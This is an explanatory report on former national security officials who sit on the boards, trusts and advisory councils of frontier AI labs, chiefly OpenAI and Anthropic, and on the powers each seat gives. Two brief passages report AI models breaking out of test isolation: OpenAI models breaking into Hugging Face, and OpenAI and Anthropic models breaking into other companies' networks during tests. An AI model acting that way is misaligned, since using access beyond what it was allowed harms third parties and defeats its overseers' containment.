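# National security officials on the boards and advisory councils of frontier AI labs

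## What power does a seat on a lab's board, trust or advisory council give?

On 13 June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, to its board of directors. He had run the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence from electronic communications, and US Cyber Command, which carries out the military's operations on computer networks. He had retired only that February, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Appoints Former Head Of US Cyber Command To Its Board*. OpenAI (2024) presented the appointment as a way to get cybersecurity help in protecting its supercomputers, its customers' data and its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Nakasone also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

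Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the few companies that train the most capable general AI models. Since 2024 the leading American labs have brought in a number of former national security officials, who held senior posts in the military, an intelligence agency, a defence, nuclear or homeland security department, or a legislative committee that oversees them. Some of these people vote on a board, some help to choose directors, and some only give advice, as the members of Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council do.

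Within a day of Nakasone's appointment, OpenAI had said he would help to protect the company from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors" (Associated Press 2024), and Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked NSA documents in 2013, had told the public never to trust OpenAI or its products again. Snowden said a company could have only one reason for giving a former NSA director a board seat (Roytburg 2024).

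All the later appointments raise the same disagreement about whether these ties carry the government's preferences into the labs' decisions or mainly give the labs expertise, access and credibility. Much depends on whether the seat lets a general help halt a model's release or only offer an opinion when asked.

### What each kind of seat allows

A director sits on a company's board and votes on its major decisions, including who runs the company. Decisions require a majority, so no single director can order anything. But Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, lets each director inspect the company's books for any purpose connected with the job.

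In exchange, directors owe the company fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty on its behalf. A director who knowingly sacrificed the company's interests to those of a former employer, whether a bank or the Pentagon, would breach the duty of loyalty. But that duty does little to constrain a retired general who sincerely believes that working closely with the armed forces is good for the company and votes accordingly. Directors of both labs have even more latitude because each lab is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Directors with different careers behind them will disagree about what benefits humanity.

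A board's most dramatic power is to dismiss the chief executive, but OpenAI's history shows the limits of that power. On 17 November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). Of the directors who took part in the firing, only Adam D'Angelo still had a seat in 2026 (Inside Philanthropy, 2026). Anyone who hoped to steer a lab from its board, whether for a government or for someone else, would have to consider how the staff might respond.

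Members of a board committee have the powers that the full board delegates to them. Often their job is to prepare recommendations. That was all OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) did when the company set it up in May 2024, with Sam Altman among its members (OpenAI 2024). The SSC has since gained the power to stop a release. Committee members owe the same duties as other directors. Some boards also admit observers, who hear the discussion and read the papers but do not vote.

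A trustee's power is less direct. Trustees hold property or rights for a purpose and owe their fiduciary duties to that purpose. Anthropic's trustees hold a right to elect directors. They cannot dismiss the chief executive or hold back a model themselves, but the directors they elect can vote to do either.

Outside advisers have no vote. When OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee, it retained two former cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin, whom the committee could consult. Such advisers, like the members of an advisory council, see only what the company chooses to show them. They owe the company what their agreements specify, typically confidentiality, but not the duties of a director. A paid counsellor, a former official on salary or retainer who advises the executives, owes the company the loyalty of an employee or contractor, and the executives can end the arrangement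 when they like.

An adviser who talks to the chief executive every morning may affect more decisions than a director who attends a few meetings a year, but outsiders can see only the director's formal powers.

### OpenAI: two boards and a committee that can halt a release

OpenAI took its present form on 28 October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the Group's equity when the restructuring closed, slightly less than Microsoft held. Its control comes from special rights to appoint every member of the Group's board and to replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers and advocates who follow the restructuring, pointed out that the Foundation's right to remove directors is not exclusive, unlike its right to appoint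 them.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI contains the binding terms. Foundation directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and to the public as beneficiary. On safety and security issues, directors of the Group may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

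The SSC belongs to the Foundation, and a contract between the Foundation and the Group gives it "an effective approval right" over what the Group does on safety and security. It can require changes to a model or stop its release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, but he may attend every meeting of the Group's board and receives the information its directors get.

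The committee has used this power. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the SSC had twice formally requested that models be delayed. He said its requests for more data had held up a model at other times, and he recalled no pushback from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this testimony encouraging but noted that nobody outside the company knows when or why the delays happened.

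The same review identified several weaknesses. The SSC consists of part-time board members, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. It can act only on what it hears about, and in July 2026 OpenAI took a week to realise that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. It is not publicly known whether the committee knew about the earlier failures to contain those models.

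OpenAI has not published the contract behind the approval right either, or explained what counts as a matter of "safety and security". Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose whether the SSC had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. If military work falls within the committee's remit, Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, is one of a handful of people with a say over it that the other directors lack; otherwise, he has one vote among many.

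Nakasone sits on the Foundation's board, the Group's board and the SSC. *Our structure* lists him as an independent director of the Foundation, and all the Foundation directors on that list except Kolter also serve on the Group's board. Inside Philanthropy still profiled him as a Foundation director in August 2026. He joined the SSC in June 2024, and OpenAI has not announced his departure from it.

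Both OpenAI boards on which Nakasone sits have grown. Two business executives joined the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in July 2026. In September the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to its own board and to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), but he is only an observer on the Group's board. If nobody has left, Nakasone now has one of eleven votes on the Foundation's board and one of nine on the Group's. His vote counts most on the SSC, which is smaller than either board.

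One of those seats could still change. The California memorandum required a "current" Foundation director besides Kolter to give up any Group seat within a year, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not yet designated anyone. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says instead that two directors should sit only on the Foundation board, and Christiano's arrival satisfies that version of the condition.

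Government's formal influence over OpenAI comes through state attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity". California's attorney general can meet senior people from the Group every quarter, and must receive 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control. The memorandum contains nothing comparable for the Pentagon, the NSA or any other federal agency. If federal security agencies influence OpenAI through its board, they do so informally, through the members' judgement and friendships.

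### Anthropic: a trust, seven founders and the employees

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed that October, describes a structure the company calls "novel". Directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

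Three special classes of stock, none with any economic rights, determine who holds power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds the single Class T share. The trust uses it to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold the single Class F share through a company they jointly own. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees other than the founders hold Class E stock, which votes on a few limited questions. Members of the public can buy Class A shares but cannot outvote the founders, however many they buy.

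The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that it would first elect one of the company's five directors and later a majority. It now elects four of seven. Anthropic wants trustees with expertise in fields including national security, AI safety, public policy and social enterprise. The trust currently has four trustees and one vacancy, and one of the trustees, Richard Fontaine, runs a national security think tank.

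Accounts differ on what the trustees can do. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the trust can stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a passage of the S-1 that denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

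Both can be right if the power is indirect. Before the flotation, Anthropic's charter required the company to warn the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, suggests this was probably to let the trust act through its directors before the step goes ahead. So a trustee with a background in intelligence or defence has no say over a particular contract, but helps choose the directors who do. Once elected, those directors owe their duties to Anthropic, not to the trust.

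The trust's majority is less firm than four seats out of seven suggests, because the trust does not have the final say over one of the four, which belongs to a "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or tries to remove the person in it without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval and put the question to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

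If the designated director sided with the three directors whom the founders elect, the trust might try to replace that director. If the committee refused and the employees backed the committee, the director would stay, and the founders' side would have four votes of seven. Mowshowitz (2026), a newsletter writer who read the prospectus closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, likewise concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

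For this to work, the nominating committee would have to object, the employees would have to agree with it, and all four directors would have to vote the same way, although each owes duties to the company as a whole. The trust could also still remove the director for misconduct. But the employees could cast the deciding vote, so a trust that tried to push the company towards a policy its staff detested could lose its majority on the board.

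An empty seat can have a similar effect. In October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three others. Before the company went public, the chief executive could break a tie, as loops noted.

The founders' share also has limits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, although Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reported that the founders can also name confidential,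 ranked successors. A trustee's seat may therefore give more power in ten years than it does now.

### Two explanations and what each predicts

According to the state-influence explanation, these ties carry the government's preferences into a lab's decisions, even if no one takes orders. Someone who has spent thirty years in the intelligence services may bring their sense of which threats are serious and which requests from Washington a patriotic company should grant. According to the access explanation, the ties mainly serve the lab by giving it contacts, contracts, expertise and credibility. Snowden's reaction to Nakasone's appointment was a blunt version of the first view, and OpenAI's announcement fits the second.

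The two views lead to different expectations.

| What to look at | If state influence dominates | If access dominates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of seat | Former officials hold votes, especially where they can stop a release or a contract | Most former officials advise and have no vote |
| Timing | Company policy moves towards the government's position after an official arrives | Appointments come when the lab wants government work, has a security problem or is in political trouble |
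| Open conflict with the government | The lab gives way, or its former officials press it to | The lab may hold its position, and its former officials help it to reach decision-makers |
| Differences between labs | Labs with more ties defer more, even among labs with similar contracts | Deference follows the contracts, and extra ties add little |
| A change of administration | The same people stay and keep the outlook of the agencies they served | The lab recruits people who know the new team |

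Some of these tests give stronger evidence than others. The type of seat is weak evidence by itself, since one vote in nine is compatible with either view. Timing is hard to interpret. If a lab hires a general and then drops a restriction on military uses of its models, the general may have persuaded it, or the lab may have decided to pursue defence contracts and hired him as part of the plan. The strongest evidence comes from cases where the government's wishes conflict with the lab's commercial interests. If a lab gave up revenue to satisfy an agency, at the urging of its own former officials, that would be hard to explain by access alone. The state-influence view has trouble explaining a lab that has many such people and still refuses a demand, even though refusing does it serious harm. Even in these cases, outsiders usually see only the decision and have to guess at the argument that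 came before it.

Treating "the government" as a single actor is also a simplification. A retired general may share the outlook of the agencies he served but disagree sharply with the current administration. Appointing him could bring the agencies' preferences into a lab without advancing the administration's.

Both explanations can be true of the same person. Nakasone might spend one meeting on how to keep foreign spies away from the model weights, the expertise OpenAI advertised, and the next persuading his colleagues that the company should do more for the military. A former official can also help the lab influence government, by explaining to old colleagues there what the models can do or why a proposed rule would be a mistake.

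Christiano's position could allow influence in both directions between OpenAI and the government. He serves on the OpenAI Foundation's board and the SSC while he remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models. According to the Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself in his government role from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

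## Which security officials have joined which labs?

OpenAI had a former intelligence officer on its board three years before Nakasone arrived. Will Hurd worked for the CIA for about nine years, then served three terms in Congress as a Republican from Texas and sat on the House Intelligence Committee. He joined OpenAI's board in May 2021. OpenAI (2021) mentioned his security career only briefly when it announced the appointment, and focused on his knowledge of technology policy and the bipartisan legislation he had co-written on a national AI strategy.

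Hurd left the board to run for president. He entered the race at the end of June 2023 and had left the board by 13 July, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023). He was the third director to leave that year, after the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink. Their departures shrank the board from nine members to six, and four of those six fired Sam Altman that November. Four votes would not have been a majority on a board of nine, though nobody knows how Hurd would have voted.

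### OpenAI since 2024

For the next eleven months no former security official sat on OpenAI's board. Nakasone, who joined in June 2024, had held far more senior posts than Hurd. He took charge of the NSA and Cyber Command in 2018, under Donald Trump, and kept both jobs under Joe Biden. According to OpenAI, he had earlier played a central part in creating Cyber Command and became its longest-serving leader. He had also served with cyber units in South Korea, Iraq and Afghanistan.

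Nakasone's seat on the Safety and Security Committee matters more now that the committee can hold back a model. In May 2024, OpenAI retained two former officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin, to advise the committee. Joyce had run the NSA's cybersecurity directorate under Nakasone, and Carlin had headed the Justice Department's national security division under Barack Obama. Neither has a vote, and it is unclear whether either still advises the committee.

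OpenAI's newest recruit, former Secretary of the Army Dan Driscoll, also has no vote. On 2 November 2026 the company named him to the new post of senior counselor for national security modernization. OpenAI expects him to work with its senior leadership and outside partners on how AI can strengthen national and cyber security, especially among US allies. He will also help OpenAI's own teams understand the operational needs of national security institutions. Much of this resembles diplomacy or sales, but working with internal teams gives him a chance to affect what OpenAI builds.

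As Secretary of the Army, the service's civilian head, Driscoll pushed for cheap battlefield drones and for buying commercial software instead of commissioning custom systems. He also became an unlikely negotiator in the effort to end the war between Russia and Ukraine. He served as acting director of the ATF, the federal agency that polices firearms and explosives, as well (Nitzberg, 2026, *Former Trump Army secretary lands new job at tech company*).

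The former Army Secretary left the Pentagon in September 2026, two months before OpenAI hired him. *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) traced his exit to tensions with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, over promotions and the scale of modernisation. OpenAI has gained someone who knows the current Army from the inside, but he fell out with Hegseth, whose office may not be willing to talk to him.

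Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, is a borderline case. He is a researcher, and his government job is in the Commerce Department, not a defence or intelligence body. But he has worked there under two administrations, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. According to the OpenAI Foundation, his work included evaluating frontier models' capabilities in areas relevant to national security.

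He is only an observer on the OpenAI company's board, but early reports overstated his new powers. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and its nonprofit.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later became one of the five founding trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### Anthropic's trustees and directors

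Another of those founding trustees was Jason Matheny, whom Anthropic introduced in 2023 as the chief executive of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military. He had directed IARPA, which funds advanced research for the intelligence services, and had worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House. This made him the first former security official to hold formal power at Anthropic, two years before the company set up its advisory council.

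Jason Matheny stepped down from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in December 2023, before it had elected any directors. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to join the AI Safety Institute. In May, the trust elected its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps.

Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, joined the trust in June 2025. He has spent his career advising the leaders of agencies and armies but has not run one himself. He worked at the State Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, and advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy. Anthropic noted that he also spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, a panel of outsiders who advise the defence secretary.

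Existing trustees select new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and no government body had a say in choosing Fontaine. Each trustee serves a one-year term. Fontaine was still a trustee on 19 November 2026, well over a year after he joined, so the other trustees have presumably renewed his term.

Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) argues that Anthropic's choice of trustees, including Fontaine, reveals what the company thinks humanity's interests are, and that the security establishment "didn't have to buy Anthropic to get a seat at the table". Anthropic names national security among the kinds of expertise it wants on the trust, which supports the argument about its outlook. The argument is weaker as a claim about control, because Fontaine is one of four trustees. The others are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, Ben Bernanke, the former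 chair of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

Anthropic announced the most recent appointment, that of Stubbs, on 21 October 2026. Most of his career has been outside security. He belonged to one of the teams that discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and he was Harvard's dean of science from 2018 to 2024. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, his security connection is his membership of JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology.

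Stubbs is also a borderline case, because his membership of JASON is an advisory role rather than a senior government post. His closest recent connection with Anthropic was through Harvard, where he advised the Faculty of Arts and Sciences on generative AI and helped to secure access to leading models, including Claude. He had left that role less than three weeks before joining the trust, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026).

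The trust's fifth seat has been empty since August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left it to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

By October 2026, the trust had appointed two new directors to Anthropic's board since Fontaine became a trustee: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, who was deputy White House chief of staff for policy coordination in Trump's first term. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026) dates Liddell's appointment to 13 February 2026.

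Anthropic did not say at the time who had elected Liddell. Loops concluded by elimination that the trust had, and Anthropic's later announcement about Narasimhan supports this. Anthropic said that Narasimhan's arrival gave trust-appointed directors a majority on the seven-member board. Shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, so the trust must have appointed the other four, including Liddell.

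Liddell held a senior White House post outside national security. He helped oversee technology, economic and regulatory initiatives, and directed the American Technology Council, which worked on modernising the government's computer systems. Before that he had been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors. He is probably better described as a business executive who knows how a Republican White House works than as a national security official.

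### The eleven founding members of Anthropic's council

Most of the security officials known to have joined frontier labs belong to Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, announced on 27 August 2025. According to Anthropic (2025), the council's broad purpose is to help the company support the US government and "closely allied democracies" in keeping a lasting technological advantage. Members help identify and develop uses of AI in areas such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research. They also help Anthropic deepen its partnerships with public bodies and develop industry standards for responsible national security work.

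These tasks do not include reviewing contracts or advising Anthropic on which government requests to refuse, though a member could raise either subject in conversation.

Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* carried the full list of founding members with their careers.

| Member | Main government posts | Whom they served |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roy Blunt | Senator for Missouri; member of the Senate Intelligence Committee | Republican in Congress |
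| David Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA; Treasury under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence | Obama and Biden |
| Richard Fontaine | National Security Council and State Department posts; adviser to Senator John McCain | George W. Bush; Republican senator |
| Christopher Fonzone | General counsel at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence; head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | Obama and Biden |
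| Lisa Gordon-Hagerty | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration | Trump, first term |
| Josh Hodges | Senior director at the National Security Council; national security adviser to House Speaker Mike Johnson | Trump, first term; Republican speaker |
| Jill Hruby | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration; director of Sandia National Laboratories | Biden |
| Mike Kuiken | National security adviser to Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer | Democratic leader in Congress |
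| Dave Luber | Director of cybersecurity at the NSA; executive director of Cyber Command | Career civil servant |
| Patrick Shanahan | Acting secretary of defence; deputy secretary of defence | Trump, first term |
| Jon Tester | Senator for Montana; chairman of the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee | Democrat in Congress |

Five members of Anthropic's advisory council made their careers with Republicans and five with Democrats, while Luber spent 38 years as a civil servant. Anthropic recruited the heads of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, from both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration.

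The eleven members know different parts of the government, though none was a general or an admiral. Tester's subcommittee oversaw about $800 billion of defence and intelligence spending. Shanahan, who spent more than three decades at Boeing before he went to the Pentagon, knows how the military buys large systems. Cohen helped run the CIA, and Fonzone was the top lawyer in the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies.

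Luber took over the NSA's cybersecurity directorate from Rob Joyce in 2024. One of them has advised OpenAI and the other Anthropic. Both men had worked under Nakasone.

Anthropic said in August 2025 that it looked forward to naming more members in the coming months. The press has reported no additions or departures since. But an adviser can leave a council like this without any announcement, so the list of eleven members is certain only as of the council's founding. Several had other jobs in the defence industry or on public commissions when they joined.

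When Anthropic launched the council, Reuters noted that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced a national security advisory council. OpenAI has instead recruited people like Nakasone and Driscoll one at a time.

### Amazon, Meta and the rest

Two large technology companies that train their own models have had former security officials in more powerful positions than a seat on an advisory council. Amazon put Keith Alexander on its board in September 2020. Alexander, a retired Army general, ran the NSA from 2005 to 2014 and was the first commander of Cyber Command. Amazon's shareholders elect its directors every year, and he was still on the board after the 2025 election. Two of the three people who headed the NSA between 2005 and early 2024, Alexander and Nakasone, later became directors of companies that train AI models.

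Amazon recruited him more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, when its main business with the security agencies was cloud computing. A company that trains AI models may therefore have appointed a former NSA director to its board for reasons other than AI.

Dina Powell McCormick joined Meta's board in April 2025. She had been deputy national security adviser early in Trump's first term and had worked in the State Department under George W. Bush. She left the board in December 2025, and in January 2026 Meta made her its president and vice chairman. She no longer has a vote on the board, but as a manager she can take part in the company's daily decisions. None of the former security officials at OpenAI or Anthropic holds an executive post of that rank.

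It is unclear whether Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX's AI business or the leading Chinese and European labs have comparable ties, so their absence from the table below is not evidence that they have none.

### Who votes and who advises

The table lists the appointments. Anthropic's ten council members other than Fontaine share a row because they have the same role and none has formal power.

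| Person | Former post | New role | Formal power | Latest known status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will Hurd | CIA officer; congressman | OpenAI director, May 2021 | Board vote | Left by July 2023 |
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the NSA; head of Cyber Command | OpenAI director and SSC member, June 2024 | Votes on both boards and on the SSC, which can halt a release | Serving; no departure announced |
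| Rob Joyce | Director of cybersecurity, NSA | Adviser to OpenAI's SSC, May 2024 | None | Unconfirmed |
| John Carlin | Head of the Justice Department's national security division | Adviser to OpenAI's SSC, May 2024 | None | Unconfirmed |
| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army | OpenAI senior counselor, November 2026 | None | Serving |
| Paul Christiano (borderline) | Adviser at the government's AI testing centre | OpenAI Foundation director and SSC member, September 2026 | Votes on the Foundation's board and the SSC; observer on the Group's board | Serving; also keeps his government post |
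| Jason Matheny | Director of IARPA; Biden White House official | Anthropic trustee, 2023 | Shared right to elect directors | Left December 2023 |
| Richard Fontaine | National Security Council and State Department posts | Anthropic trustee, June 2025; council member, August 2025 | Shared right to elect a majority of directors | Trustee in November 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs (borderline) | Member of JASON | Anthropic trustee, October 2026 | Shared right to elect a majority of directors | Serving |
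| Chris Liddell (borderline) | Deputy White House chief of staff | Anthropic director, February 2026 | Board vote | Serving in October 2026 |
| Ten other council members | Defence, intelligence, nuclear, legal and congressional posts | Anthropic advisory council, August 2025 | None | No change announced |
| Keith Alexander | Director of the NSA; head of Cyber Command | Amazon director, September 2020 | Board vote | On the board in 2025 |
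| Dina Powell McCormick | Deputy national security adviser | Meta director, April 2025; president and vice chairman, January 2026 | Executive authority | Executive since January 2026 |

OpenAI and Anthropic have fifteen former security officials between them, excluding borderline cases and people who have left, and assuming Joyce, Carlin and the whole council are still in place. Nakasone is the only one who votes on a board. Fontaine votes on the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors, and the other thirteen can only advise. If Christiano, Stubbs and Liddell also count, five of the eighteen have some kind of vote.

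That ratio is roughly what the access explanation predicts. But a simple count gives every seat equal weight, and at OpenAI the votes belong to members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can stop a release. In September 2024 the company named four members: Zico Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. If all four remain, Christiano is the fifth, and two of the five have worked on national security questions for the federal government.

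At Anthropic, the security professionals are further from the decisions, and none of the directors has had a career in defence or intelligence. Fontaine helps to choose the directors who supervise Anthropic's executives, and he also sits on a council that helps those executives find government uses for their models. He is the only person with both roles.

The administrations these people served give some support to each explanation. Nakasone led the NSA under presidents of both parties, which fits the idea of an agency outlook that survives elections. The 2026 appointments look more like an effort to keep up with whoever is in power, since Liddell worked for Trump in his first term and Driscoll in his second. But two people are weak evidence of a trend, and Driscoll left on poor terms with his boss. When Anthropic chose its council, Trump had been back in office for seven months, yet none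 of the eleven members came from the political ranks of his new administration, and five had made their careers with Democrats. A company courting only that administration would probably not have picked them, but one that wanted contacts whichever party won the next election might well have.

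## What do labs gain from former security officials?

The claim that labs recruit former security officials for access combines three benefits. A former official may understand threats that a lab's own staff do not, may know the people in government whom the lab wants to reach, and may make outsiders trust the lab more. A lab can get one of these benefits without the others. For example, it could buy expertise from a consultant it never publicly names, but a former general can improve its reputation only if people know he has joined.

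### Expertise in keeping spies out

A frontier lab's most valuable possessions are the files that contain its models' weights. Anyone who copied them could run the models without paying for the research and training behind them, and could remove their safeguards. A criminal gang may give up on a well-defended company and try another, but a foreign intelligence service can keep trying for years, recruit an employee, or tamper with equipment before it reaches the building.

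Nakasone has experience with both cyberattack and defense because he spent almost six years running the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones. OpenAI also hoped he would help it learn how AI could detect and respond to cyberattacks on hospitals, schools and banks. In Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board*, Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee at the time, stressed Nakasone's knowledge of election security and of competition with China.

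A former security official on a lab's board can judge whether its security engineers have enough money and authority, and whether a precaution is worth the delay it causes researchers. When the lab's security chief asks for a bigger budget, the other directors may find a former NSA director easier to believe, because the chief has an obvious interest in the answer. Security engineers are better suited to much of the practical work. They, rather than a part-time director, decide which employees can access the model weights, watch for unusual data transfers and attack their own systems to find gaps.

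But OpenAI could have got most of that expertise from an adviser. The month before, it had retained Rob Joyce, the former NSA cybersecurity chief, who was closer to the technical work than Nakasone. Expertise explains why OpenAI wanted somebody from the NSA, but it explains less well why the company gave Nakasone a vote on its board.

Some of the labs' most embarrassing security failures in 2026 involved the actions of their own models rather than spies. In The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, questioned the labs' fitness to advise the Pentagon on AI risks, pointing to OpenAI and Anthropic models that had broken into other companies' networks during tests. Officials who spent their careers fighting foreign hackers have some preparation for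 this, since badly isolated networks are a familiar problem at the NSA. But predicting what a model will do when it finds a gap in a network's isolation takes knowledge of models, which computer scientists such as Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano provide on OpenAI's safety committee.

Anthropic's council has a different mix of skills. Only Dave Luber made his career in cybersecurity. Jill Hruby and Lisa Gordon-Hagerty know about nuclear weapons, which helps a lab decide what its models should refuse to explain. A university physicist could not easily replace them, because much of the subject is classified. They can tell Anthropic in general terms which lines of questioning should worry it, but they cannot share classified facts with engineers who are not cleared to see them.

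### What a clearance permits

A security clearance belongs to a person. It allows them to see classified information up to a certain level, but only where their work gives them a reason to. A retired official who still holds a clearance cannot browse his old agency's files or tell his new colleagues what he remembers from those files.

A company needs its own facility clearance, which is an administrative finding that it is eligible for access to classified information, according to the *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2018) from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that vets contractors. A company cannot apply for one itself. Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance* explains that a sponsor must request it, and that until then none of the company's employees may handle classified material for the company. The sponsor is either the agency that wants the work or a contractor that already has a clearance. The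 company must also show that it needs the information, usually because it has won or is pursuing a contract that requires it, according to Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*.

The vetting covers the people in charge as well as the premises. Federal rules in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, require clearances for the company's senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats. Anyone else with the authority to influence the company's management may also need one, unless the government allows the board to exclude that person from classified matters by formal resolution. The rules also require the company to have a record of lawful conduct and to be free of foreign control that the government considers too great.

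When Nakasone joined OpenAI, the company gained no right to see classified information, but he could help with the slow application process. He knows what a secure facility looks like and what sort of security officer an agency will trust, and the government has already vetted him many times. By Jones's figures, DCSA processes roughly 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and sends 67 per cent of them back as incomplete, and it gives applicants no timetable.

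Anthropic reached defence and intelligence agencies more quickly by agreeing in late 2024 to supply its models through Amazon and Palantir, a data analytics company already approved for classified operations. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) traces Claude's wide use in the Defense Department to the Palantir partnership. In February 2026 Claude was still the only frontier model on the military's classified systems, while models from OpenAI, Google and xAI ran on unclassified ones, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

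Anthropic's deal with Palantir suggests that labs don't need former officials to get into classified work. When Anthropic made the deal, Jason Matheny had already left its trust, Richard Fontaine had not yet joined, and the advisory council did not exist. OpenAI was still behind after having a former NSA director on its board for twenty months. Palantir, which had the necessary approvals, helped Anthropic more than the former director had helped OpenAI.

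### Budgets, introductions and what contracts already provide

Former officials may be more useful in the rest of the sales process. The Pentagon spends money that Congress has set aside for particular purposes, so a colonel who wants a product may have to wait for another budget to buy it. A company new to defence sales can waste a year pursuing someone who has no money to spend. Jon Tester, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that writes the defence budget, could warn Anthropic about that. Patrick Shanahan has worked in defence purchasing as both seller and buyer, and when he joined Anthropic's council he also sat on the board of Leidos, a large government contractor. He could suggest contacts if Anthropic wanted another partner like Palantir.

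Dan Driscoll is the clearest case of a lab hiring a former official for access to government. He pushed the Army to buy commercial software, so he knows which offices resisted and why. Gwanhoo Lee, a business professor at American University, told Rogelberg that OpenAI hires significant officials to strengthen its relationship and business with government agencies. The rules for people who have just left office determine how freely Driscoll can approach his old colleagues.

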